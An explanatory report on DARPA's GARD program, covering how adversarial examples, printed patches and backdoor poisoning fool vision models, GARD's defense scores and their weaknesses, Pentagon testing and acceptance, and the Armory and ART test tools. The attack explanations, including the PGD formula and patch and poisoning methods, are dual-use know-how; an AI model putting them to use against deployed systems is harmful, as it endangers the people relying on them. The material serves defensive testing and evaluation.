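# DARPA's GARD program and the move of its adversarial robustness tools into Pentagon testing

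## Deceptive inputs to machine learning and how the Pentagon tests what it buys

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US military. DARPA solicited proposals in 2019 and wound the program down in fiscal 2024. It focused on defending machine-learning models against adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a model's input or training data that cause a wrong output. GARD's contractors wrote open-source software for testing such defenses. Some of it went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, later renamed the Super Intelligence Office, where engineers rebuilt it for people who test military systems. Whether those people now routinely test against deliberate attacks depends partly on how the attacks work and partly on how the Pentagon decides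 that a system is good enough to accept.

### How an attacker finds a bad input

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them so that the function correctly labels a large collection of pictures whose labels are already known. An attacker can cause a wrong label by altering the picture, without changing the function. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this an evasion attack in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, is close to the original and still recognizable to a person, but the model misclassifies it. Researchers had described such examples for spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out how to produce them for neural networks using the model's gradients.

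A gradient here is a list with one entry for each color value in the picture. Each entry shows whether the model's error would rise or fall, and how fast, if that value increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the error, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it.

The usual way to do this is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. It repeats one update:

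$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x^{t}$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. $\nabla_{x} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every color value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size, in whichever direction hurts the model. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ takes any picture that has strayed outside that set and returns it to the nearest one inside. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

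Mądry and colleagues ran this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could move at most 8 from its original, in steps of 2. A value originally at 120 could therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it stood at 127 and the gradient pointed up, the next step would take it to 129 and the projection would put it back at 128. Their training attack took seven such steps from a random starting point inside the allowed range, and their hardest test took twenty. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full permitted size.

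### Patches and poisoned data

Noise of this kind is hard for a person to see, but it is also hard to deliver, since the attacker usually has to reach the digital picture somewhere between the camera and the model. An adversarial patch avoids that problem because it is a printed pattern that the attacker places in the scene to make a vision model miss or mislabel an object. The attacker changes only a small region of the picture, but can change it as much as the printer allows. In the formula above, only $\mathcal{S}$ differs, because it now allows large changes to the pixels in that region instead of slight changes to every pixel. People may well notice the patch. HEART's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for a test library that IBM adapted for Pentagon use, lists "invisibility" as one goal of attacks on object detectors, meaning that the detector no longer reports the object.

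A printed pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and after the camera has degraded it, so attackers optimize it over many simulated views at once. NIST describes several physical attacks that worked, including printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass for somebody else, and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the pattern has to defeat the model in many candidate boxes of different sizes, but researchers have fooled them too.

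Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples so that the model learns the wrong thing. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training samples so that the model associates the pattern with a wrong answer. The finished model behaves normally until the pattern appears in an input. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, which makes them hard to carry out. They are also easy to miss, because a test set without the pattern won't reveal them. A supplier can do similar damage by tampering with the model's parameters directly, which matters to any buyer who starts from someone else's trained model.

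### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient that PGD uses. An attack by someone who knows the parameters and everything else about the model is called a white-box attack. Few real adversaries will know that much, but NIST justifies testing against such attackers on the grounds that they represent the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This is often enough, because recent methods can estimate the gradient or search along the boundary between two labels, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access at all can still try a transfer attack, which means building a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it and hoping that the result also works on the target. NIST classes transfer attacks as black-box methods, while *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial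 Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Army Cyber Institute briefing (Bastian, 2022), calls the no-access case "hidden box" and describes all three levels of access in military terms. In its examples, an adversary gets white-box access by identifying the open-source parts of a model or stealing the code. Black-box access comes from capturing a device with the model sealed inside or probing a remote service. A hidden-box attacker guesses at the surveillance system from what is known of American tactics.

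Bastian's briefing includes a test of the hidden-box case. One face-recognition network stood in for the deployed system, and a network of a different design, trained on different faces, served as the attacker's substitute. Attacks that the team generated on the substitute with FGSM had a substantial effect on the deployed network over 100,000 image pairs. Mądry and colleagues got a more mixed result with a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD examples. It labeled 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly, and a seven-step white-box attack cut that to 50.0%. The same attack cut accuracy to 64.2% when built on an independently trained copy of the hardened network, but only to 86.0% when built on a copy trained without attacks. The training against attack probably accounts for much of the difference from Bastian's result. How much a defender gains by hiding a network depends on how good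 a substitute the attacker can build.

A threat model is a written description of what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. A robustness figure without one means very little. The figure also depends on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that its designer knew about the defense and built the attack to beat it.

### Why random trials miss the risk

Suppose a tester draws 300 pictures at random from the kind the system will encounter, and the model gets every one right. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% at $p = 1\%$. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound would fall to about 0.1%.

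The arithmetic is sound as long as future inputs come from the same distribution as the test images, but an attacker chooses the input. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it read 99.2% of the evaluation images correctly. They then altered each image with one FGSM step, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. A larger random sample would have measured the original accuracy more precisely without revealing this weakness.

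Adding random noise to the test pictures does not help much either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, and a rough calculation can treat each as having the same small effect on the loss. If an attacker pushes every value in the harmful direction, all 3,072 effects add up. If a tester pushes each value up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and their typical total is about the square root of 3,072, or 55. Random noise therefore does roughly 1/55 of the damage of chosen noise of the same size. Real gradients are less even and the loss is not linear, but the gap is still large.

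In symbols, an ordinary test estimates the average loss over inputs, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$. Under attack the relevant quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes. This is still an average over pictures, but for each picture it takes the worst change allowed. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the tester runs an attack such as PGD and takes what it finds. Testers call the score on untouched inputs clean accuracy and the score under attack robust accuracy, and GARD built its own scores for defenses on the gap between the two.

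Measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, because a successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, while a failed attack may only have been weak. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They found some reason to trust PGD, since the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points on individual pictures. But they acknowledged that much worse inputs could exist that an attack following gradients would not find. HEART's glossary defines "attack failure" as a run that finishes without performing well, for instance because it took too few steps. Testers must rule this out, so an adversarial test takes more skill to run than a test on a random sample.

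### From developmental testing to acceptance

The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War, and its newer manuals, such as *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), carry that name. It has two main stages of testing, developmental and operational. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary, describes developmental testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) as verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements. It describes operational testing as validation, which checks whether the system does the job it is for. Federal law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

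For a drone that detects vehicles with a vision model, engineers in developmental testing might run the model on labeled imagery and compare its detection rate with the rate the contract requires. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers would fly the drone over a range and try to find vehicles with it. Testers could add deliberate attacks at either stage, by running PGD against the model in developmental testing or by putting printed patches on the vehicles in operational testing.

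Acceptance is the government's decision, based on test evidence, to take delivery of a system or approve it for fielding. The Defense Science Board and *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divide the responsibilities as follows.

| Stage | Who does it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Contractors and the military services' test organizations | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
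| Operational testing | The services' independent operational test organizations | Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) |
| Acceptance | The service's acquisition program and its senior acquisition officials | Service acquisition executives and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |

A large weapon program follows a fixed order of testing. At Milestone A, the program sets out a test strategy. Milestone B formally establishes the program and begins the engineering phase, when most developmental testing takes place. Developmental results and early operational results then inform the decision at Milestone C to begin production. Initial operational testing follows, on production or production-representative units, before full-rate production begins.

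Testers supply evidence, and acquisition officials make the decisions. DOT&E's one firm power is over major programs, which by law need its approval for their operational test plans. A program counts as major above $525 million in research and testing costs or about $3.1 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. About 270 programs of all kinds were on the joint oversight list in 2023. An AI model that a unit buys as a small software purchase falls far below those thresholds, and DOT&E may never see its test plan.

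The office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) put the eventual cut at about 74% of staff and nearly 80% of the budget, deeper than the order implied if both counts start from the same base. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO also asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of smaller and faster programs. Meanwhile, DOT&E has taken its annual reports off the public web and now requires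 a department access card to read them, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what any given program tested. A department official justified the change by saying that adversaries could use AI to compile American vulnerabilities from the reports.

GAO's 2025 report distinguishes policy, which requires a course of action, from guidance, which programs may ignore. The general test instruction from the Department of Defense (2020) is policy, as is the instruction from the Department of Defense (2024) that took over its operational and live-fire parts. The guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems is guidance, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates it to February 2025. A November 2025 memorandum from Hegseth called for less test oversight and leaner test requirements, and as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies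 before the end of the year, according to GAO.

### Four levels of standing

A test tool can be popular with researchers but irrelevant to what the Pentagon buys. Its standing can be judged on four levels, each requiring different evidence.

1. Available: a tester in the department can obtain the tool and run it. A public code repository is enough to show this.
2. Used by some programs: at least one identifiable program has run it on a system that the program was developing or buying. A demonstration by the tool's own makers does not count.
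3. Required by rule: binding policy obliges programs to run the tool, or the kind of test it performs.
4. Able to hold up acceptance: a bad result, or a missing one, can delay or stop delivery, production or fielding.

A tool need not reach these stages in order. A program manager could write a robust-accuracy threshold into one contract and refuse delivery of a model that misses it, even without a department-wide rule. A rule could also exist on paper while programs comply with it loosely. If a rule requires only that a model be "robust", a program can satisfy it by testing on blurred pictures and random noise, which leaves the risk from a deliberate attacker almost unmeasured. The rule has to name deliberate attack, and preferably a threat model, to require the kind of testing GARD's software was built for.

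## What GARD set out to do and how it scored a defense

DARPA posted its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), which contains the full program rules, on February 12, 2019. The agency believed that research on adversarial attacks had become an arms race and that defenders were losing. Each new defense stopped the attacks its designers had in mind, and then somebody published an attack that got around it. DARPA saw more promise in adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used to harden their networks, because it works against any attack that stays within a fixed set of changes. But it was slow and offered no protection outside that set, so a network trained to resist slight changes to every pixel gained no protection against a printed patch.

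Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who launched GARD, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities" while it made machine learning practical. The announcement gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Siegelmann wanted defenses that would cover the many attacks possible in a given situation, and she cited the immune system as an example to follow because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

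The solicitation set three objectives:

1. Develop a theory of what makes a machine-learning system vulnerable or defensible.
2. Develop general defense algorithms that follow from principles and do not just answer one known attack.
3. Build and apply an evaluation framework, based on realistic scenarios, that shows which defense works best in a particular situation with the resources available.

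GARD's scope included poisoned training data as well as altered inputs, and attackers with white-box, black-box or no access. DARPA emphasized physical changes, such as stickers on a street sign, which few researchers had studied. Some defenses protect an image only after it has entered the system, so they don't help if the sign was altered before the camera saw it. DARPA also wanted work on sound and video, since nearly all earlier research had used still images.

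### Who built the defenses and who tested them

GARD was to last 48 months, in three phases. Phase 1 took 12 months and dealt with single sensors. Phase 2 took 18 months and added multiple cameras or microphones, black-box attacks and backdoors. Phase 3, also 18 months, added white-box attacks, combinations such as video with sound, and defenses that could adapt or collect more data while running. Every team building defenses had to work on still images and on either audio or video. The image datasets were to be on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and each phase was to include at least one physical-world test.

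DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first developed theories and defenses. The second covered evaluation, and DARPA expected to make only one award in it. The evaluation team would build the testbed, program the published attacks into it and implement standard defenses for comparison. A government evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through this solicitation, would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations on that testbed.

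DARPA wanted objective results, so an organization selected for defense research could not win any part of the evaluation work. A team that graded its own defense could get a better score by choosing a weak attack or by comparing its defense with a badly tuned standard one.

Bruce Draper, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, had taken over from Siegelmann by 2020, when *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) cited the program page under his name. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, he said that GARD had about 15 partners, and that universities did most of the work on algorithms while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. According to DARPA (2021),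 MITRE generated datasets and scenarios for the testbed, which Two Six built under the name Armory.

The awards for defense research ran to a few million dollars each:

- **University of Southern California:** $4.86 million for a project on learning robust representations, from January 2020 to May 2024, according to the federal award record in HigherGov's *HR00112020009*.
- **Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago:** $3.09 million, ending in February 2024, according to HigherGov's *HR00112020003*.
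- **University of Maryland:** $3.08 million, ending in May 2024, according to HigherGov's *HR00112020007*. The university's own account, UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, describes a team under Tom Goldstein that planned to work on evasion, poisoning and certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed.
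- **Intel and Georgia Tech:** a "multimillion-dollar" effort with Intel as prime contractor. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) describes its first-phase aim as better object detection through "coherence", meaning that the things a detector reports should fit together in space, over time and in meaning.

DARPA paid out the university awards in stages. Maryland's agreement began at $186,000 for a 12-month base period and grew as the agency extended it. DARPA had told bidders in the solicitation to assume a start date of December 1, 2019. Month 48 would then have ended in November 2023, so these agreements ran a few months longer than planned.

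GARD also funded theoretical work. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) acknowledges a GARD agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning", and *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), by a team that included Jeremias Sulam and Raman Arora, acknowledges another. Sulam's team studied what robustness guarantees a learned model can achieve, which is close to the wording of DARPA's first objective.

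Two of GARD's program managers described success differently. Siegelmann said at the launch that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not expect any single defense to stay perfect forever, since none ever had in cybersecurity. He hoped developers would share common software, so that when someone found a new attack, others could quickly write and distribute a defense. He saw the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an existing open-source library from IBM, as a tool for people who build AI systems, and Armory as a tool for people who test them. By April 2024 Alvaro Velasquez was the program manager speaking for GARD, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024).

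### Four accuracies and two scores

To score a defense, GARD needed four measurements of accuracy on the same task. DARPA gave each a letter:

- $N$ is the accuracy of the undefended model when nobody attacks it.
- $P$ is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- $B$ is the accuracy under attack with a standard defense, for which DARPA suggested adversarial training.
- $M$ is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

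The Defense Figure of Merit, or DFOM, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

The attack lowers the model's performance by $N-P$, and the defense recovers $M-P$. A DFOM of 0 means that the defense recovered none of the loss, and a DFOM of 1 means that the model performs as well under attack as it did without one.

Some situations are much harder to defend than others, so a DFOM of 0.4 could be poor in one scenario and excellent in another. The second score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense or DIBD, adjusts for this by dividing the new defense's gain by the gain from the standard defense:

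$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A DIBD above 1 means the new defense beats the standard one. DARPA considered DIBD more useful than DFOM for comparing results across scenarios.

Suppose a model labels 90% of pictures correctly and an attack cuts that to 10%. With the standard defense the model gets 40% right under attack, and with the new defense it gets 58%. Then

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{0.58-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.6 \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{0.58-0.10}{0.40-0.10} = 1.6$$

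The Phase 1 goal for images was a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3, so this defense passes. For Phase 2 the numbers rose to 0.7 and 2, and the same defense fails on both. It would need to get more than 66% of pictures right to meet the DFOM goal and more than 70% to meet the DIBD goal. (DARPA printed the two numbers side by side and did not spell out whether a defense had to beat both.)

Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. If the new defense in this example lowered that accuracy from 90% to 75%, both scores would stay the same as long as $M$ was still 58%. A military unit that rarely meets an attacker would have to work with the lower accuracy every day. DARPA also asked for other measurements, including false alarms and missed attacks for defenses that try to detect attacks, but the numerical goals used only DFOM and DIBD.

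### Goals that some defenses could not reach

The two scores are related. The standard defense has a DFOM of its own, which in the example is $0.30/0.80 = 0.375$. Dividing the new defense's 0.6 by that figure gives 1.6, the same as the DIBD. This always holds, because $N-P$ cancels:

$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{\text{DFOM}_{\text{new}}}{\text{DFOM}_{\text{standard}}}$$

A defended model under attack will rarely do better than the undefended model with no attack. If $M$ cannot exceed $N$, the new defense's DFOM cannot exceed 1, so DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the standard defense's DFOM. In the example, this limit is $1/0.375$, or about 2.7. The Phase 3 goal for images was a DIBD above 3, which the new defense could reach only by labeling more than 100% of the pictures correctly.

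Every DIBD goal can therefore be met only if the standard defense does badly enough. The table lists DARPA's goals and the condition each one implies.

| Phase | Image goal (DFOM / DIBD) | Standard defense must restore less than | Sound and video goal (DFOM / DIBD) | Standard defense must restore less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% | 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 50% | 0.7 / 10 | 10% |
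| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 33% | 0.95 / 100 | 1% |

The condition matters for images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD. If an ordinary network would score 95% without an attack and zero under attack, adversarial training restores 48% of the lost accuracy, and no defense can achieve a DIBD much above 2. A team working on that dataset would need a nearly perfect defense to meet the Phase 2 goal and could not meet the Phase 3 goal. GARD planned to use larger, harder image collections, where the standard defense might restore less and leave more room for improvement. Even so, a team's chance of success depended on the dataset as well as the quality of its work.

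For sound and video, the Phase 3 goal of 100 makes sense only if the standard defense barely works. DARPA may have assumed this. It noted that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems and no defenses against them, and that most video tools applied image methods frame by frame. But when the standard defense restores almost nothing, $B-P$ is tiny and the score becomes very unstable.

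In a hypothetical test on 1,000 audio clips, the undefended model gets 900 right without an attack and 100 under attack. A new defense raises the score under attack to 870, for a DFOM of 0.96, which passes. If the standard defense gets 107 right, the DIBD is the 770 clips the new defense recovers divided by the 7 the standard one recovers, or 110, which also passes. If the standard defense gets 108 right, the DIBD is 96, which fails. One more correct clip for the standard defense changes the result, although the new defense did equally well both times. If the standard defense recovers no clips, DIBD is undefined.

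### Lucky samples and weak attacks

Both scores would vary with the inputs a tester drew, so DARPA asked for histograms rather than single numbers. It said each phase's targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the values from random input samples for a given attack. For example, a tester would draw 100 random sets of pictures, run the same attack on each and calculate 100 values of DFOM.

The wording can be read two ways. If the 90th percentile of those values has to reach the target, a defense passes when about 10 of the 100 sets reach it. If the defense has to reach the target on 90% of the sets, it needs 90. DARPA introduced the rule to account for statistical variability, which suggests that it meant the stricter second reading, though the literal phrase fits the first better.

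On either reading, the rule protects against a lucky draw of pictures but not against a poor choice of attack, since the attack stays the same across all the samples. A poor choice of attack is the more serious risk, because a weak attack inflates the score.

DARPA warned that a weak attack combined with a weak defense could be used to game $N-M$, an auxiliary measure that the solicitation calls "Net Defense Effectiveness". It is the accuracy still missing with the defense in place, so a smaller number is better. Suppose $N$ is 90%, the attack cuts the undefended model only to 85%, and the defense raises that to 86%. The remaining gap of 4 points looks excellent, although the defense has done almost nothing. DFOM is fairer here, giving a score of 0.2 because the defense restored one of the five lost points.

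DFOM overstates how well a defense works when the attack is strong against the undefended model but weak against the defended one. This can happen if the defense scrambles the gradients that the attack follows without making the model more robust. If an attack cuts an undefended model's accuracy from 90% to 10% but leaves the defended model at 80%, the DFOM is 0.875. An adaptive attack might cut the defended model to 20%, which would lower the DFOM to 0.125. DIBD has the same weakness. A new defense will look better than it is if it faces attacks that nobody has adapted to it while the standard defense faces attacks that researchers have refined against it for years.

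GARD relied exclusively on published attacks, and DARPA put developing new ones out of scope for performers. This caused trouble because a published attack cannot have been designed to beat a defense that came later. The evaluation team was to add new attacks as researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one. But DARPA did not say that the team should redesign an attack to beat each new defense, which an adaptive test requires. White-box access would have helped, but it is not enough against a defense that makes the model's gradients misleading.

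DARPA reported in 2021 that developers often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, then found that a small variation defeated it. Google Research therefore contributed "test dummies", a self-study collection of defenses that used common ideas and that their makers knew to be broken. Researchers could use them to practice finding faults.

Besides the two scores, DARPA wanted teams to report computing time, energy use, the cost of training the defense and how much the attacker needed to know, because it regarded robustness as a problem with several objectives. A defense could beat its numerical goal and still be impractical because it took too much computing power. Each evaluation scenario was also to have its own threat model because, according to DARPA's program page, *GARD*, many existing measures of robustness were simplistic and perhaps irrelevant to security.

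### No military systems, but a testbed for others to use

GARD was basic research into the general characteristics and limits of machine learning. DARPA excluded attacks on military or other government systems, along with any extension to military datasets. The scenarios were not to imitate any specific Defense Department operational system, and military-specific sensors were not a focus. DARPA expected to place no restrictions on publication.

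The exclusion let university teams publish their results and companies release their code without anyone having to expose a weakness in a deployed weapon. Draper argued to the Open Source Initiative that openness still served defense, since an adversary who could make self-driving cars crash all over a city would not need to attack the military. But the exclusion also limits what a military buyer can learn from a GARD score. A defense that recovers 70% of lost accuracy on public photographs may do better or worse on infrared images from a drone, and the program was not set up to test this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related program would address the military more specifically.

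DARPA also ruled out several neighboring subjects:

- theft of data or models, and attacks on privacy
- game theory and the general use of AI in conflict
- ordinary cybersecurity for systems that happen to contain machine learning
- robustness to random noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that almost never occur by chance
- methods that only detect an attack, which could form part of a defense but were not enough alone

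GARD's evaluation team had to provide a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", define new test scenarios, deliver its test results, and maintain a library of published attacks and GARD's defenses. All performers had to give DARPA their source code and representative input data. By Phase 3, testbeds were to be "ready for transition", which in DARPA's usage means ready to hand over to people who will use them.

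In December 2021 DARPA announced that Armory, the ART library, the Google study materials and APRICOT, a dataset of photographed adversarial patches, were available in a public repository. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office published an entry about the program on its website, DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), which listed Draper as project lead and DARPA as sponsor. Neither the release nor the entry shows that a defense program had tested anything with the software.

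The solicitation did not name an organization to receive the testbed or maintain it after month 48. The eventual recipient, the Chief Digital and AI Office, did not exist until 2022 (DefenseScoop, 2024), when GARD was in its third year.

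## How Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox run a test

Armory, the testbed that Two Six Technologies built for GARD, loads the data and the model, starts the attack and records the scores. Most of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started before GARD. To run a test, a researcher describes it in a short text file and types one command.

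### Making one attack fit any model

An attack such as PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common frameworks for building neural networks, can both calculate it, but they use different commands. ART surrounds each model with a wrapper, which is code that gives every model the same set of commands, so a researcher does not have to rewrite PGD for each framework.

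*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the wrapper's commands. `predict` returns the model's score for each possible label, and `fit` trains the model. A black-box attack can work with `predict` alone. A white-box attack also needs `loss_gradient`, which returns the term $\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x, y)$ from the PGD formula, and sometimes `class_gradient`, which returns the gradient of the score for each label. The wrapper also stores the lowest and highest values an input can take, so that an attack doesn't produce a pixel brighter than white.

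Each attack in ART is a class, a unit of code that bundles settings with functions. The PGD class takes a wrapped model, a limit on the size of the change to a picture, a step size and a number of steps. Its `generate` function takes pictures and returns altered ones. A timing log in Armory's *Measurement Overview* records a `generate` call for FGSM, the one-step attack. `generate` calls two helper functions, the second helper calls `loss_gradient` in the wrapper for the Keras framework, and Keras does the arithmetic. With a PyTorch model, the same attack code would call the PyTorch wrapper instead.

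Version 1.0.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had wrappers for nine machine-learning libraries. It also had one for any Python function that returns predictions, which lets a tester attack a model without access to its parameters.

A tester can also give the same wrapper a list of defenses that process each input in turn before it reaches the model. One of these is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in a picture and may remove some of the attacker's noise with it. Other defenses in the library change how the model trains, as adversarial training does, or try to flag suspicious inputs while the model is running.

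DARPA listed four families of threat that ART covers:

- **Evasion:** altering an input to a finished model.
- **Poisoning:** tampering with the training data.
- **Extraction:** copying a model by sending it many queries.
- **Inference:** working out private facts about the training data from the model's behavior.

GARD had ruled out theft of models and attacks on privacy, so Armory's scenarios use only evasion and poisoning.

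### What the configuration file contains

The Armory code repository includes a small CIFAR-10 test called `cifar_short.json`. The developers use it to check that the software works, so it trains the model only briefly and attacks ten pictures. It has the same layout as the full-size tests.

| Part of the file | Setting in this test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, first 10 pictures, 5 at a time | What the model has to label |
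| Model | Armory's PyTorch network for CIFAR-10, trained for 1 pass over the data | What the attacker tries to fool |
| Attack | ART's PGD, white-box, limit 0.031, step 0.007, 2 steps, 1 random start | What the attacker does |
| Defense | None | What protects the model |
| Metric | Accuracy, and the largest change to any color value | What Armory records |
| Scenario | Image classification | Which procedure Armory follows |
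| System | Name of the software container, graphics processors, output folder | Where the test runs |

The attack's limit and step size are on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, the limit of 0.031 is about 8, the same limit Mądry and colleagues used, and each step is about 1.8.

To try a different attack, the tester changes only the attack's name and settings in the file. This works because Armory requires every attack and defense to be a subclass of the corresponding ART class. A subclass inherits the functions of an existing class and may replace some of them. Armory can therefore call `generate` on any attack, regardless of how the attack works, and evaluators can test a team's new defense with attacks they already have.

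The common interface had drawbacks. According to Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ART accepted data only in the format of NumPy, a Python library for arrays, so the software had to convert data from the framework's own format and back, which its developers acknowledged was inefficient. A tester who wanted to inspect the model inside the wrapper had to go through internal variables, because ART had no official command for reaching it. Designers of adaptive attacks often need this kind of access to see exactly what the defense does.

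Armory checks each file against a fixed schema before running it. The developers' tests include deliberately broken files, such as one with no scenario and one that names an unsupported framework. The schema catches errors like these, but a file that specifies a very weak attack still passes.

### From the command to the results

A full run goes through these steps:

1. The tester types `armory run` and the name of the file.
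2. Armory checks the file and downloads any dataset, trained parameters or container it doesn't already have.
3. Armory starts the container, a package that holds a fixed set of software versions and keeps them separate from the rest of the computer.
4. Inside the container, Armory builds the model in its ART wrapper, trains it or loads saved parameters, and adds the defense if there is one.
5. The model labels the untouched pictures, and Armory scores the answers.
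6. The attack alters the pictures, the model labels them again, and Armory scores those answers too.
7. Armory saves the scores in a results file and removes the container.

The container is meant to make results repeatable. In release 0.16.0 it held ART 1.12.1, PyTorch 1.12 and TensorFlow 2.10, according to the release notes in *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Two laboratories using that container run the same code even if their own computers have different versions installed. The results file records the Armory version, and if somebody has modified and rebuilt the source code, the version number includes an identifier for the exact revision. Testers can also run Armory without the container, using the versions installed on their own machines.

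Armory also prepares each dataset the same way for every defense, so that a limit of 0.031 always allows the same amount of change. If one team supplied pictures on a scale from 0 to 1 and another on a scale from 0 to 255, that limit would allow a visible change in the first case and almost none in the second. Since release 0.12, any further processing has had to happen inside the model.

The results file lists the model's scores on clean and attacked inputs and the size of the change the attack made. For CIFAR-10, this is the largest change to any single color value, so a tester can confirm that the attack stayed within its limit. For a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong answer, Armory scores the model's answers on attacked inputs against both the true label and the attacker's chosen label. Both scores are useful because a model can avoid the attacker's label and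 still get the picture wrong. Armory can also log the computing time that the model and the attack use, which DARPA wanted teams to report.

The short test uses only ten pictures, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of accuracy. The test can show that the software runs, but its accuracy figure means little.

### Three runs to score one defense

One run tests one version of the model. GARD's scores needed the four accuracies $N$, $P$, $B$ and $M$, which take three runs:

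| Run | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | $N$ | $P$ |
| Standard defense | Not used in DFOM or DIBD | $B$ |
| New defense | Not used in DFOM or DIBD | $M$ |

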